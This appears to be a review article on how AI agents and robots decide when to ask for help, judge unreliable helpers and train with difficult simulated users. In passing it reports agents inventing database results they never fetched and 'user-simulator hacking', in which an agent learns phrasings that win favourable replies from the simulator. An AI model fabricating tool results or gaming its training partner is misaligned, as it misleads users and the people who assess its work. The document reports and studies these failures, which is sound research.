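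The researchers fitted a logistic model to these responses:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90 · b − 8.60 · b · q

Here h is the person's disposition, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Busyness, b, is the shortest time the person could take to reach their next job, divided by the time they have. Request frequency, q, is the share of the past five encounters in which the robot asked for something. It is always multiplied by b, so frequent requests make people less likely to help when they are busy but make no difference when they are free.

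The formula gives these probabilities of helping when the robot has asked in two of the last five encounters:

| Person | On a break | Just enough time to help | Only enough time for their own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more helpful than average | 92% | 74% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 20% | 4% |
| One standard deviation less helpful than average | 8% | 2% | under 1% |

A moderately helpful person on a break is more likely to help than a very helpful person in a hurry, so a robot that knew only how helpful each person usually is would ask the wrong one.

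The full model correctly predicted 78 percent of responses from people who were not in its training data. A model with disposition alone was right 71 percent of the time and one with circumstances alone 70 percent, both little better than the 69 percent achieved by predicting that nobody ever helps.

Nanavati and colleagues then built the models into robots that decided when to ask, and tested them on another 100 people. The robot with the full model asked 7.8 times per session and got help 3.8 times. The robot that considered only disposition, which resembles a HOP-POMDP, asked 10.4 times and got help 3.5 times. Each correct room earned one point and each request lost 0.2, so the full model scored 2.74 and the disposition-only model scored 1.80. More than half of that difference came from making fewer requests, so the size of the advantage depends on how much one values people's time.

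The robot starts with a broad belief about each new person's disposition, and it may ask for help partly to learn more about it. It also revises that belief more slowly than Bayes' rule would. The model mispredicted 22 percent of responses, and some players said they had not felt like helping at the time. The researchers therefore pull predictions close to 0 or 1 towards the middle, so that one surprising refusal changes the belief less.

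A real robot would find this harder because it would have to guess how much time each person had from signs such as walking speed or calendar entries, whereas the virtual robot knew exactly. The model also doesn't account for whether help is accurate. The researchers counted wrong or accidental help, which made up only 4 percent of responses, as no help. They warn that a robot that learns who is helpful will keep returning to the same people. Since earlier studies found that women tend to be more helpful, or that others expect them to be, women could end up with more than their share of the work.

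### Persuasion and usefulness

A person's willingness to help can also change during a conversation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a robot that shares jobs, such as packing a gift box, with a person. A language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability p that the person will agree to the next request. When the robot assigns the work, it divides the penalty for using the person's time by p, so the penalty is four times as large for someone who agrees a quarter of the time as for someone who always agrees.

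In one trial, the estimate p fell to 0.05 after the person refused twice. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and p rose to 0.8. An agent that treated the estimate of 0.05 as a fixed trait of the person and stopped asking would have lost this help. Across all 18 participants, people accepted 55 percent of requests at first and 86 percent after the robot negotiated.

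The estimates were fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.11 in a sample of 33. This was a rough check, though, because the researchers compared each estimate with the share of requests the person had accepted so far, not with what the person did next. In 80 simulated trials, the estimate made almost no difference to success. The robot finished 51 trials with it and 50 without it. The simulated job included opening a package, which the robot couldn't do alone, so it had to ask for help however unwilling the person seemed. The estimate did slightly reduce the person's share of the work, from 28 to 25 percent.

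Even a willing helper may be no use. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) therefore predict what help will achieve, not whether the helper is willing. Their robot explores unfamiliar ground, and a human supervisor can redirect it by marking a point on a map. The researchers trained a neural network on 134 simulated missions to decide when to alert the supervisor and to predict how much progress the robot would make after an intervention and on its own.

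Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking photographs of objects that it had found:

| Alerts | Area explored | Alerts per session | Alerts that led to useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | – | – |
| Whenever the robot stops or finds no new ground | 596 m² | 17.0 | 47% |
| Learned | 678 m² | 10.7 | 63% |

The robot with learned alerts covered more ground with fewer interruptions, and its supervisors reported the lowest workload. Much of the benefit may have come from the robot predicting its own progress rather than the helper's. In simulations with novice supervisors, the robot explored 199 square metres when its network learned neither prediction, 216 when it learned to predict the robot's own progress, and 217 when it also learned the prediction about the helper. With expert supervisors the figures were 220, 225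 and 232, so the prediction about the helper made more difference. The simulated supervisors always responded at once, so these comparisons don't cover helpers who fail to respond.

### Judging helpers by their advice

The office robot asks for a fact, but a helper may instead recommend an action, such as "go north". Asmar and Kochenderfer treat a recommendation as an observation whose probability depends on how good the helper is. Let Q(s, σ) be the long-run value of taking action σ in state s. The probability that the helper recommends σ is then

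P(σ | s, λ) = exp(λ · Q(s, σ)) / Σ exp(λ · Q(s, σ′))

where the sum runs over all the actions σ′ that the helper could recommend. This is called a softmax model, and λ measures the helper's quality. Suppose that three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3. A helper with λ = 0 recommends each of them a third of the time. With λ = 1 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and with λ = 5 the helper recommends the best action more than 99 percent of the time.

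The agent doesn't know λ, so it considers five types of helper, with λ equal to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. It keeps a joint belief, which gives a probability to every combination of a state and a type of helper. After taking action a, observing o and hearing recommendation σ, it updates as follows:

b′(s′, λ′) = k · P(o | s′, a) · P(σ | s′, λ′) · Σ P(s′, λ′ | s, λ, a) · b(s, λ)

This is the usual belief update with an extra factor for the recommendation, and the sum now runs over types of helper as well as states. One piece of advice can change the agent's view of both the world and the helper. Suppose the agent is sure of the state, thinks the helper equally likely to have λ = 0 or λ = 1, and hears a recommendation for the worst of the three actions. A random helper (λ = 0) gives that advice with probability 0.33 and the better helper (λ = 1) with probability 0.09, so the agent's belief that the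 helper is random rises from 0.5 to 0.79. If the agent is unsure of the state, the same advice might be sensible in a state it had thought unlikely. The agent then also updates its belief about the state, and learns less about the helper.

None of the five types gives bad advice on purpose, which would require a negative λ. To compute the Q values, Asmar and Kochenderfer first solve the task without an ask action. They then use the result to predict what helpers will recommend, and solve the task again with the ask action included.

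A helper's quality may also change, for example when a person gets tired. One version of the agent therefore assumes that the helper keeps the same type at each step with probability 0.95 and otherwise switches to one of the other four at random. If this agent receives no advice, its belief about the helper gradually returns towards equal probability for all five types.

### Results in the chase

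In the chase for a moving target, each request uses a move. The table gives the average score per chase, with the number of requests in brackets. An agent that never asks scores −10.77.

| Helper's true λ | Always expects near-expert advice | Infers quality | Infers quality and allows for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | −15.01 (21.6) | −11.28 (0.3) | −12.64 (5.8) |
| 1 | −11.74 (9.2) | −11.01 (5.3) | −11.09 (6.4) |
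| 2 | −9.41 (5.7) | −9.13 (4.5) | −9.15 (4.5) |
| 5 | −7.34 (3.5) | −7.36 (3.2) | −7.41 (3.0) |
| 10 | −7.05 (3.2) | −7.06 (3.0) | −7.17 (2.8) |

Inferring the helper's quality prevents most of the over-reliance and barely reduces performance when the helper is good. With random advice, the trusting agent lost 4.2 points compared with never asking, while the agent that inferred quality lost 0.5. The inferring agent made 0.33 requests per chase. Each run had 15 chases with the same helper, so it gave up after about five requests in total.

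With the two worst helpers, even this agent did slightly worse than one that couldn't ask, because it had to use moves to find out that the advice was poor. The helper with λ = 1 still gave useful advice when getting it took no moves. In a separate test where recommendations arrived at every step without a request, an agent that inferred the helper's quality scored −8.0 with this helper, against −10.7 for an agent without help. The loss in the table therefore came from the moves used to ask, not from the advice.

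When Asmar and Kochenderfer replaced a good helper with a bad one partway through a run, the agent that expected changes recovered quickly. The other agent took much longer because it had become confident in the helper. The drawback is that the agent that expects changes keeps checking on a helper who is always bad, which is why it made 5.8 requests per chase to the random helper. The researchers calculated that it forgets nearly everything it knows about a helper in about 33 steps, roughly the length of one chase.

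The method also worked with a helper who did not fit the softmax model. This helper named a direction when the target was close to certain walls and the agent was not, and was otherwise silent. The two agents that inferred quality scored −7.46 and −7.35, far better than the agent without help. But the agent that always expected near-expert advice scored −7.53, so nearly all of the benefit with this helper came from having advice rather than from estimating its quality.

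A wrong estimate can also be fairly harmless. *HARPS* (2021) describes a simulated drone that hunts a moving target over a square kilometre and can question a person who watches a map and security cameras. The drone caught the target in 63 percent of trials without help, and in 82 percent with a helper whose availability and accuracy were both 90 percent. *HARPS* also varied the helper's true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed, each from 30 to 95 percent. True accuracy affected the drone's performance, but assumed accuracy had no clear effect. Drones that underestimated their helper's accuracy did slightly better than those that overestimated it. A helper who was right only 30 percent of the time could still be useful, because the drone could treat each answer as evidence for the opposite.

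The drone did not do significantly worse with help than without it in any of these tests. Each combination had only 50 trials, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of ten points. But the result also probably differs from the chase because the drone chooses a question and a flight path together, so it keeps flying while it waits for an answer, and because it has its own camera, which is right 98 percent of the time. The chasing agent stands still for every request. Estimating the helper's quality matters more when asking uses up time the agent needs for the task.

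### Missing out on a good helper

An agent that can learn about its helper only by asking for advice may never ask. Asmar and Kochenderfer found this in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover crosses a grid and decides which rocks are worth collecting. In the version with four rocks, agents lost one point for each request for advice. The agents that inferred the helper's quality made no requests, whether the helper was random or excellent, so they never found out that some of the helpers were good.

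Without help, the rover scored 10.2 points per trip. An agent that always expected near-expert advice scored 11.8 with the best helper, so the agents that never asked missed 1.6 points per trip. With a random helper, the same agent scored only 3.2, which is 7 points less than without help. Asmar and Kochenderfer say that not asking was rational, and that the agents would have asked if they had started with a strong belief that the helper was good.

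Whether the refusal is sensible depends on how long the agent will work with the helper. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the helper is excellent and an 80 percent chance that the advice is random, and that the agent can find out which by trusting the helper for one trip. The agent loses an average of 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 5.3 points on that trip. It then gains an average of 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 points on each later trip, because it keeps asking only if the helper turned out to be excellent. These gains make up for the initial loss after 17 more trips, or sooner if the agent can stop trusting the helper after one or two bad recommendations. An agent that plans only to the end of the current trip will never run this test, however many trips lie ahead.

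The office robot had the same problem in 2011. Rosenthal and colleagues initially had it assume that nobody was available, and the version that always followed its current plan learned very slowly because the plan didn't include any questions. Their random actions solve this but are wasteful, since many of them are turns rather than questions. Nanavati and colleagues use a more selective planner, which can ask a stranger because the answer would be informative and leave alone someone who has refused several times.

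### Comparing the helper with oneself

The office robot should follow an answer only if the helper is more accurate than its own best guess, so it needs to estimate its own accuracy as well as the helper's. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) applies this to a language model that can consult six other models as advisors. For each question, the system estimates the probability that each advisor's answer is correct and that the model would be correct by itself. Each estimate starts at one half and changes whenever the system learns which answers were right. The estimates also depend on the kind of question, because an advisor that is good at one subject may be poor at another.

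The model then consults its advisors if

T · (ρ − κ) ≥ (1 − T) · δ

where T is the estimated probability that the best advisor is right, κ is the model's accuracy alone, ρ is its accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ is how much accuracy it loses to bad advice. The left side is the expected gain from good advice and the right side is the expected loss from bad advice. For example, if the model is right 66 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with good advice, and bad advice costs it 16 points, it should consult when T is at least 0.40. A stronger model that is right 80 percent of the time alone should wait until T reaches 0.62.

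Feng and colleagues tested the system by replacing a growing share of the advice with answers that were fluent and on topic but wrong. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-14B, on the harder set of questions:

| Share of advice replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy when it always sees the advice | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
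| Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem consults | 90% | 83% | 76% | 61% | 21% |

A model that always received the advice fell below the no-help baseline once a quarter of the advice was misleading. BaRe-Mem stayed above the baseline throughout, mainly by consulting less. Another version gave more weight to the more reliable advisors but had to consult on every question. It did better than the model without estimates, but still fell below the baseline when most of the advice was wrong. Ranking the advisors doesn't help much if none of them is reliable. BaRe-Mem needs to find out afterwards which answers were correct, and many agents never get that information about the people they ask.

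An agent also has to act sensibly on its estimates. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models in 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. Each scenario required three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result or take over, and had rules explicit enough to calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97 percent of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 57 to 82 percent.

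These errors often came from responding to evidence in the wrong way, not from ignoring it. Three of the other models changed their decision when, and only when, new evidence about the partner warranted a change, but they sometimes chose the wrong action. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

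Models also paid to test partners when the test was not worth the fee. In 32 such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that the models bought, 61 could not have improved any later decision. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected losses by only 0.046.

In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would infer about the partner. The models then avoided some of their earlier mistakes but made new ones. A language-model agent may therefore need to calculate explicitly what a question or a check is worth, even when its estimate of the helper is perfect.

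## The case for training with unhelpful helpers

An agent that estimates its helper's reliability needs a model of how help can fail, such as each office worker's availability or a list of five types of adviser. Real people may fail in ways the model leaves out. Some researchers therefore train the agent without an explicit model, using helpers who are sometimes absent or distracting. They reward the agent for finishing the task and let it learn what to do in each case. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compares this approach to domain randomization, a method from robotics that varies a simulated world during training so that the robot works better in the real one.

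The argument for it starts from what training rewards. If the helper is present in a share η of the training tasks, training tries to maximize

η · J(present) + (1 − η) · J(absent)

where J is the agent's average reward in each case. With a helper who is always there, η = 1 and the second term disappears. The agent can then learn habits that fail completely without help, and its reward never falls because of them. With any lower η, those habits reduce the reward.

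### A part-time teacher

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a kitchen robot is the clearest test of this argument for training with silent helpers. The robot has to find an object, and it can turn, look up or down, move forward a quarter of a metre, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within a metre of the object with the object in view, and fails if it has not done so after 500 actions. It earns 10 points for success and loses 0.01 points for each step, with no extra penalty for asking for help. When asked, the teacher replies with an image that marks the object, or a blank image if the object is out of view.

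Zhang and colleagues trained four robots. One could not ask for help, and the other three had a teacher who was present in 100, 75 and 25 percent of searches, respectively. Training used ten kitchens and five kinds of object. The tests added five new kitchens and two new kinds of object, cups and bread. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the success rate without a teacher and the second is the rate with one.

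| Teacher during training | Familiar kitchens and objects | New kitchens | New objects | New kitchens and objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cannot ask) | 35.2% | 18.6% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| In every search | 4.8% / 70.9% | 1.3% / 71.4% | 0.3% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 26.3% |
| In 75% of searches | 33.9% / 72.1% | 18.1% / 50.1% | 18.5% / 24.8% | 6.7% / 8.6% |
| In 25% of searches | 40.6% / 51.6% | 23.1% / 35.7% | 13.3% / 15.1% | 7.9% / 6.6% |

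In familiar kitchens, training with a teacher who was sometimes absent prevented nearly all of the over-reliance. Without help, the 75 percent robot came within about a point of the no-help baseline, and the 25 percent robot beat it. With help, the 75 percent robot did as well as the robot whose teacher had always been present in training.

The best training schedule depends on how often the teacher will be present after training. If the teacher is present in a share p of searches, the robot trained on the 75 percent schedule succeeds in 33.9 + 38.2p percent of them, and the robot trained on the 25 percent schedule succeeds in 40.6 + 11.0p percent. The two rates are equal at about p = 0.25, so a designer who expects the teacher to be present more often than that would do better with the 75 percent schedule.

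Training with part-time help looks worse in unfamiliar surroundings. In new kitchens with a teacher present, the 75 percent robot succeeded in 50.1 percent of searches, compared with 71.4 percent for the robot that always had help in training. By the same calculation, constant help during training is better here if the teacher will be present in more than about 44 percent of searches. When both the kitchens and the objects were new, the two robots trained with part-time teachers did worse with help than the baseline robot did without it.

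This is probably because the teacher's image marks a cup as clearly as an apple, so a robot that depends on the image can find an object it has never seen. The robots with part-time teachers had to learn to recognize the five training objects on their own, and that skill is less useful for finding cups.

They also became less skilled at asking. In familiar kitchens, the robot with constant help almost never asked twice in a row. A second request would have given it no new information. Repeats made up 5 percent of requests for the 75 percent robot and 14 percent for the 25 percent robot, which had the least practice.

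The simulator in this experiment gave the robots a signal showing whether the teacher was present, and the teacher was either present or away for the whole search. The robots could learn one way of searching with help and another without it, and use the signal to choose between them. The office robot of Rosenthal and colleagues has no such signal and has to ask to find out whether anyone is there. Without the signal, the kitchen robot might also mistake silence for an answer. If an unanswered request produced a blank image, that image would look the same as a reply that the object is out of view.

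### Customers who change the subject

Silence is simple to add to training, but distraction requires a helper who talks. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built a user simulator, a language model that plays the human in tests or training. It plays customers who deal with an AI agent by text. Drawing on marketing research and logs of real chats, the researchers chose four difficult behaviours:

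- **Unavailable services:** the customer asks for something the agent cannot do, such as reserving a window seat through a system that has no seat selection.
- **Tangents:** the customer brings up unrelated topics, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience:** the customer threatens, insults or hurries the agent after a failure or delay.
- **Incomplete messages:** the customer writes something like "Book train, 2" or sends a message before finishing it.

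The customers still supply everything the agent needs. The simulator splits each customer's goal into separate facts, such as the day and the number of people, and tracks which ones the customer has mentioned. If the customer is about to leave without mentioning some of them, the simulator adds them to the customer's last message. The researchers also reran any conversation in which a fact still seemed to be missing. Failures should therefore come from how the agent handles the customer, not from missing information.

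Most tangents are only partly off-task. A customer may give the details of a train booking and then ask which city to visit first, so the message still contains what the agent needs. A reply is fully off-task when it contains nothing the agent needs, for example if the customer complains about being ignored instead of giving the details.

Shim and colleagues tested five models on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, which covers restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis, and on 157 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, set in an airline and a shop. The table gives the share of tasks completed with cooperative customers and with customers who go off on tangents.

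| Model | Bookings, cooperative | Bookings, tangents | Customer service, cooperative | Customer service, tangents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 45.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 49.4% | 21.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 6.8% |

Of the four behaviours, tangents reduced success the most, by an average of 29.1 percent in relative terms, or about 11 percentage points. Incomplete messages caused a relative drop of about 18 percent, unavailable services 12 percent and impatience 11 percent. Combining behaviours could reduce success further. GPT-4.1-mini completed 88 to 89 percent of bookings when customers only went off on tangents or only sent incomplete messages, but 76 percent when they did both.

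Agents failed at the main job more often with talkative customers. The number of bookings that Qwen3-235B failed to make rose from 59 to 189. About once per conversation, it also invented results for database requests it had not made, compared with once every three conversations with cooperative customers.

GPT-4.1-nano had a different problem. It responded badly to tangents, so it received the most complaints, and these used up its steps. Each agent had 30 per conversation, counting both messages and database requests. On booking tasks, the share of conversations in which GPT-4.1-nano ran out of steps and failed rose from 15 to 44 percent.

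The step limit explains part, but not all, of the loss. When Shim and colleagues allowed 50 steps, the gap between cooperative and talkative customers shrank from 21 to 13 points for Qwen3-30B and from 14 to 10 points for GPT-4.1-nano.

These complaints make ignoring a tangent risky. The parcel robot could safely ignore a remark about the coffee machine, but if a booking agent says nothing about a customer's holiday, it may get a complaint instead of the next detail it needs. The agent does better to reply briefly and return to the booking. Any method that filters messages by relevance would have to allow for such replies.

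The agents also had no way to give up. In an earlier trial, they could transfer a customer to a human colleague, and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative customers, 58 with customers who wanted unavailable services and 87 with impatient ones. Shim and colleagues removed the option because the agents used it too often. An agent that can hand over a difficult conversation may therefore fail differently from those in the table.

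These five models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also do badly with difficult users. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Gemma 4 31B completed 65 percent of shop tasks with ordinary simulated customers, but only 18 percent on average with customers who were skeptical, incoherent, impatient or confused. That test did not include talkative customers, so it does not confirm the effect of tangents.

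### Practice with difficult customers

Shim and colleagues then asked whether training could reduce these losses. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 1,308 successful booking conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and simulated customers. One version learned only from conversations with cooperative customers. For the other two versions, 40 percent of the conversations were with cooperative customers and the rest were with difficult ones. The total number of conversations stayed the same, so any improvement comes from the mix and not from extra data.

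| Training conversations | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 91.6% | 61.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| 15% for each difficult behaviour | 93.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% | 86.9% |
| 30% incomplete messages, 10% for each of the others | 91.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 82.3% | 86.6% |

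The mixed training raised average success by about 8 points without making the agent worse with cooperative customers. About 60 percent of the gain came from customers who wanted unavailable services. The agent trained only on cooperative customers had never learned to decline these requests and kept looking up the same instructions instead. About 130 examples, 10 percent of the data, were enough to raise success to 85.7 percent, and adding 50 percent more examples made no further difference.

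Practice with tangents had a much smaller effect, raising success with talkative customers by 4.3 points, although tangents had done the most damage to models without this training. Learning the booking task itself helped far more. Before any fine-tuning, most of the small models that Shim and colleagues tried completed fewer than 4 percent of tasks, even with cooperative customers. After training on cooperative customers alone, Qwen2.5-3B completed 83.1 percent of tasks with talkative ones, compared with 57.3 percent for the much larger Qwen3-235B without fine-tuning. A developer whose agent gets distracted may therefore gain more from making it better at the task than from exposing it to distractions.

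### When part of the answer goes missing

Training seems to help less when the helper's information doesn't arrive. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each sentence of a cooperative simulated user's replies a 20 or 40 percent chance of being replaced with an "inaudible" marker. The simulated user was not told which sentences had been replaced.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, on booking tasks from ToolWOZ and shop tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. These are the success rates when the agents later faced a user who lost 40 percent of sentences:

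| Sentences lost in training | Bookings, 4B | Shop, 4B | Bookings, 2B | Shop, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 30.7% |
| None | 74.6% | 41.2% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 40.2% | 66.8% | 26.5% |
| 40% | 74.8% | 39.2% | 62.1% | 38.9% |

Training with incomplete replies did not reliably improve on training with complete ones. Its biggest advantage in the table is 5.6 points, for the smaller model on shop tasks. That could easily be chance, since three runs of a single setup on booking tasks differed by up to 6.1 points. Trained this way, the larger model also did 7 to 9 points worse on shop tasks when the user's replies were complete. Bao and colleagues tried mixing different rates of loss and raising the rate gradually, but neither gave a reliable gain.

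Warning the agent that replies might be incomplete did not help either. It asked five times as often after a lost sentence, but its success rate changed by less than 2 points. The researchers also examined 150 booking conversations at the point where a fact the task needed seemed to be missing. Restoring the user's full reply raised the success rate by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41 percent of that gain, or 25 percent in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every lost sentence recovered only 12 percent. Much of the lost information did not matter, and the agents were poor at recognizing which facts the task still needed.

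Shim and colleagues may have got better results because of how they trained their agent. It imitated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini had dealt successfully with a difficult customer, whereas Bao and colleagues' agents had to discover good responses through reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the standard method, the agent attempts each task several times, and every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how that attempt compares with the average. When the user is unreliable, that credit depends partly on luck. An attempt may succeed because the user happened to provide the crucial sentence, and the agent's useless turns then get as much credit as its good ones.

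Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, compares individual turns. Before each turn, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The method then finds turns from different attempts in which the agent had reached the same situation. For each one it calculates

credit = (γᵏ · R − group average) / spread

where R is the final reward, k is the number of turns left, and γ = 0.95 makes an early success worth more than a late one. The group average covers the turns in the same situation, and the spread is how much rewards vary across attempts at the task. The method adds this credit to the usual credit for the whole attempt.

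Suppose that in four attempts the agent knows which restaurant to book but not the date. In two attempts it asks for the date and succeeds four turns later, so asking has a value of 0.95⁴ = 0.81. In the other two it repeats a failed search and never succeeds, so repeating the search has a value of 0. The group average is 0.41, so asking gets positive credit and repeating the search gets negative credit, even if the attempts also differed in which sentences had gone missing earlier.

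STAGPO raised the smaller model's success on booking tasks to 76.8 percent when 40 percent of the user's sentences were lost in both training and testing, compared with 72.0 percent for GRPO with similar settings. The larger model reached 81.5 percent with STAGPO and 74.8 percent with GRPO. When Bao and colleagues trained the models with STAGPO on complete replies only, the smaller one reached 72.9 percent with the unreliable user and the larger one 80.8 percent. Training with lost sentences therefore added 3.9 points for the smaller model but only 0.7 for the larger one, which gained mainly from better learning in general.

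*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Agents trained in deliberately imperfect environments did better both in such environments and in normal ones. The kind of imperfection may explain the difference, since Bao and colleagues point out that they removed information the reward depends on. Practice can teach an agent to recover from a disturbance if recovery is possible, but the agent may have no good response to learn if a lost fact never arrives.

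The "inaudible" marker also makes the problem easier by showing the agent where something is missing, which a real person who forgets to mention a detail wouldn't do. The kitchen robot had a similar advantage, since it knew when its teacher was away.

### Failures that training left out

The main objection to this approach is that it may only prepare agents for the failures they have practised. Shim and colleagues tested their fine-tuned agent on the same four behaviours it had trained on, so their results don't show how it would handle others. The kitchen teacher, Shim and colleagues' customers, and Bao and colleagues' user never gave false answers, so an agent trained with them had no reason to learn to doubt what it heard.

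In one test in the kitchen experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave images with distorted markings to the robot that had always had a perfect teacher. They shrank the marked shape to as little as 60 percent of its height or width and moved its edge by up to five pixels. Success in familiar kitchens fell from 70.9 to 58.8 percent, still far above the no-help baseline. The robot could tolerate some imprecision without practice, but the distorted markings still pointed to the right object, and a teacher who marked a potato as an apple would be a much harder test.

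*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tests the objection more directly. It fine-tunes Gemma 4 31B on shop conversations with either ordinary simulated customers or a mix of ordinary and more varied ones. It then tests both versions with the four difficult types, which come from a different simulator.

| Customer in the test | Ordinary customers in training | Mixed customers in training |
|---|---|---|
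| Ordinary | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Skeptical | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Incoherent | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Impatient | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Confused | 27.5% | 40.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement with difficult customers came from the confused ones, who kept questioning what had already been said. The researchers note that this behaviour was common among the varied customers in training and rare among the ordinary ones. The objection seems largely right here, because training helped most with behaviour similar to what the agent had practised on. Even with mixed training, the agent failed with most difficult customers.

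The same researchers had 36 people play customers in 239 live chats. The agent with mixed training completed 36.4 percent of tasks, against 29.5 percent for the other version. With about 120 chats for each agent, this 7-point difference could be due to chance. The difference in unwanted actions was clearer, with a rate of 10.2 percent for the agent with mixed training and 18.6 percent for the other version.

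An agent can also adapt too closely to the simulator, which *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls user-simulator hacking. For example, it may learn to phrase its questions to get favourable replies from the particular language model playing the user. Agents trained with a very predictable simulator earned high rewards in training but did worse when a different model played the user, while those trained with a more random version of the simulator held up better.

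Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found a similar problem with general-purpose assistants. They trained one assistant with a language model instructed to act like a user, and another with a simulator trained on real users' messages. Both assistants scored about 88 out of 100 when the instructed model played the user. When the simulator played the user, the first scored 72.9 and the second scored 82.5. A third assistant, trained with instructed users who had varied personalities such as "impatient", scored 80.3 with the simulator, so varying the personalities closed most of the gap between the first two.

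In a study of 283 people doing writing tasks, participants chose the first assistant's responses over the untrained model's 50.6 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the second assistant's responses over the untrained model's 58.1 percent of the time. The tasks did not involve failing help, but the results show that an agent can improve greatly with its training partner without improving at all with people.

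People may also respond to the trained agent in ways the simulator leaves out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated impatient users, and some of what it learned carried over to real participants. But participants answered fewer questions when they used the trained assistant, which the simple model of impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. A simulator would miss this if its users lost patience regardless of what they had already said.

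Training agents with a wider range of user behaviours may help them work with unfamiliar users. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to show 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as refusing to clarify a request or changing its requirements partway through. They then trained one group of agents with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user, and tested both groups with nine simulators that were new to them. The first group did better with all nine, scoring 29.5 on average against 26.1. The simulator had also learned from real people's messages and their accounts of what they were thinking, so the 13 behaviours may explain only part of the difference.

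## The case for better questions and relevance checks

Useless help is sometimes the agent's own fault. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example in which a user looking at a financial table asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. One language model asks the user for more context, is told only that the question is about the operating loss carryforward, and gives a wrong total. Another asks which period the user means, is told the end of 2019, and answers correctly.

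This suggests a third approach, in which the agent asks precise questions to prevent much of the useless help and checks each reply for relevance to keep the rest out of its decisions. In the belief update, P(o | s, ask) depends on how the agent words the question. Precise wording makes the replies differ between states. Without it, the helper may give the same reply in every state, which leaves the agent's belief unchanged.

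Agents could ask much better questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examined 609 questions from agents that operate computers for people. Only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 percent were about one the user had already stated and 23 percent were about no requirement at all.

### An agent with a notebook

*Asking for Knowledge* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early agent that combined both ideas. The agent acts in a simulated world of rooms and objects and can question a knowledge source. Each question consists of a question word such as "where's", an adjective and a noun. The source looks the question up in a list of facts and returns the matching one, or "I don't know" if there is none. The facts are always true, but many are irrelevant to the task. For example, an agent looking for Mary's toy can also ask about Tim's.

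In a task called Object in Box, the agent must find Mary's toy, which is in one of two suitcases. Opening either suitcase ends the game, so the agent must first find out which toy is Mary's and where it is. The answers change from game to game, so the agent can't memorize them. The agent can form 1,056 questions from its vocabulary, but only three are useful in this task.

The agent keeps replies in a notebook, which starts with one group containing only the instruction. When a reply arrives, the agent compares it with every note and scores their similarity from 0 to 1 based on the words or word pairs they share. The reply joins any group that has a sufficiently similar note. If it matches several groups, they merge, and if it matches none, it starts a new one. The agent reads only the group that contains the instruction.

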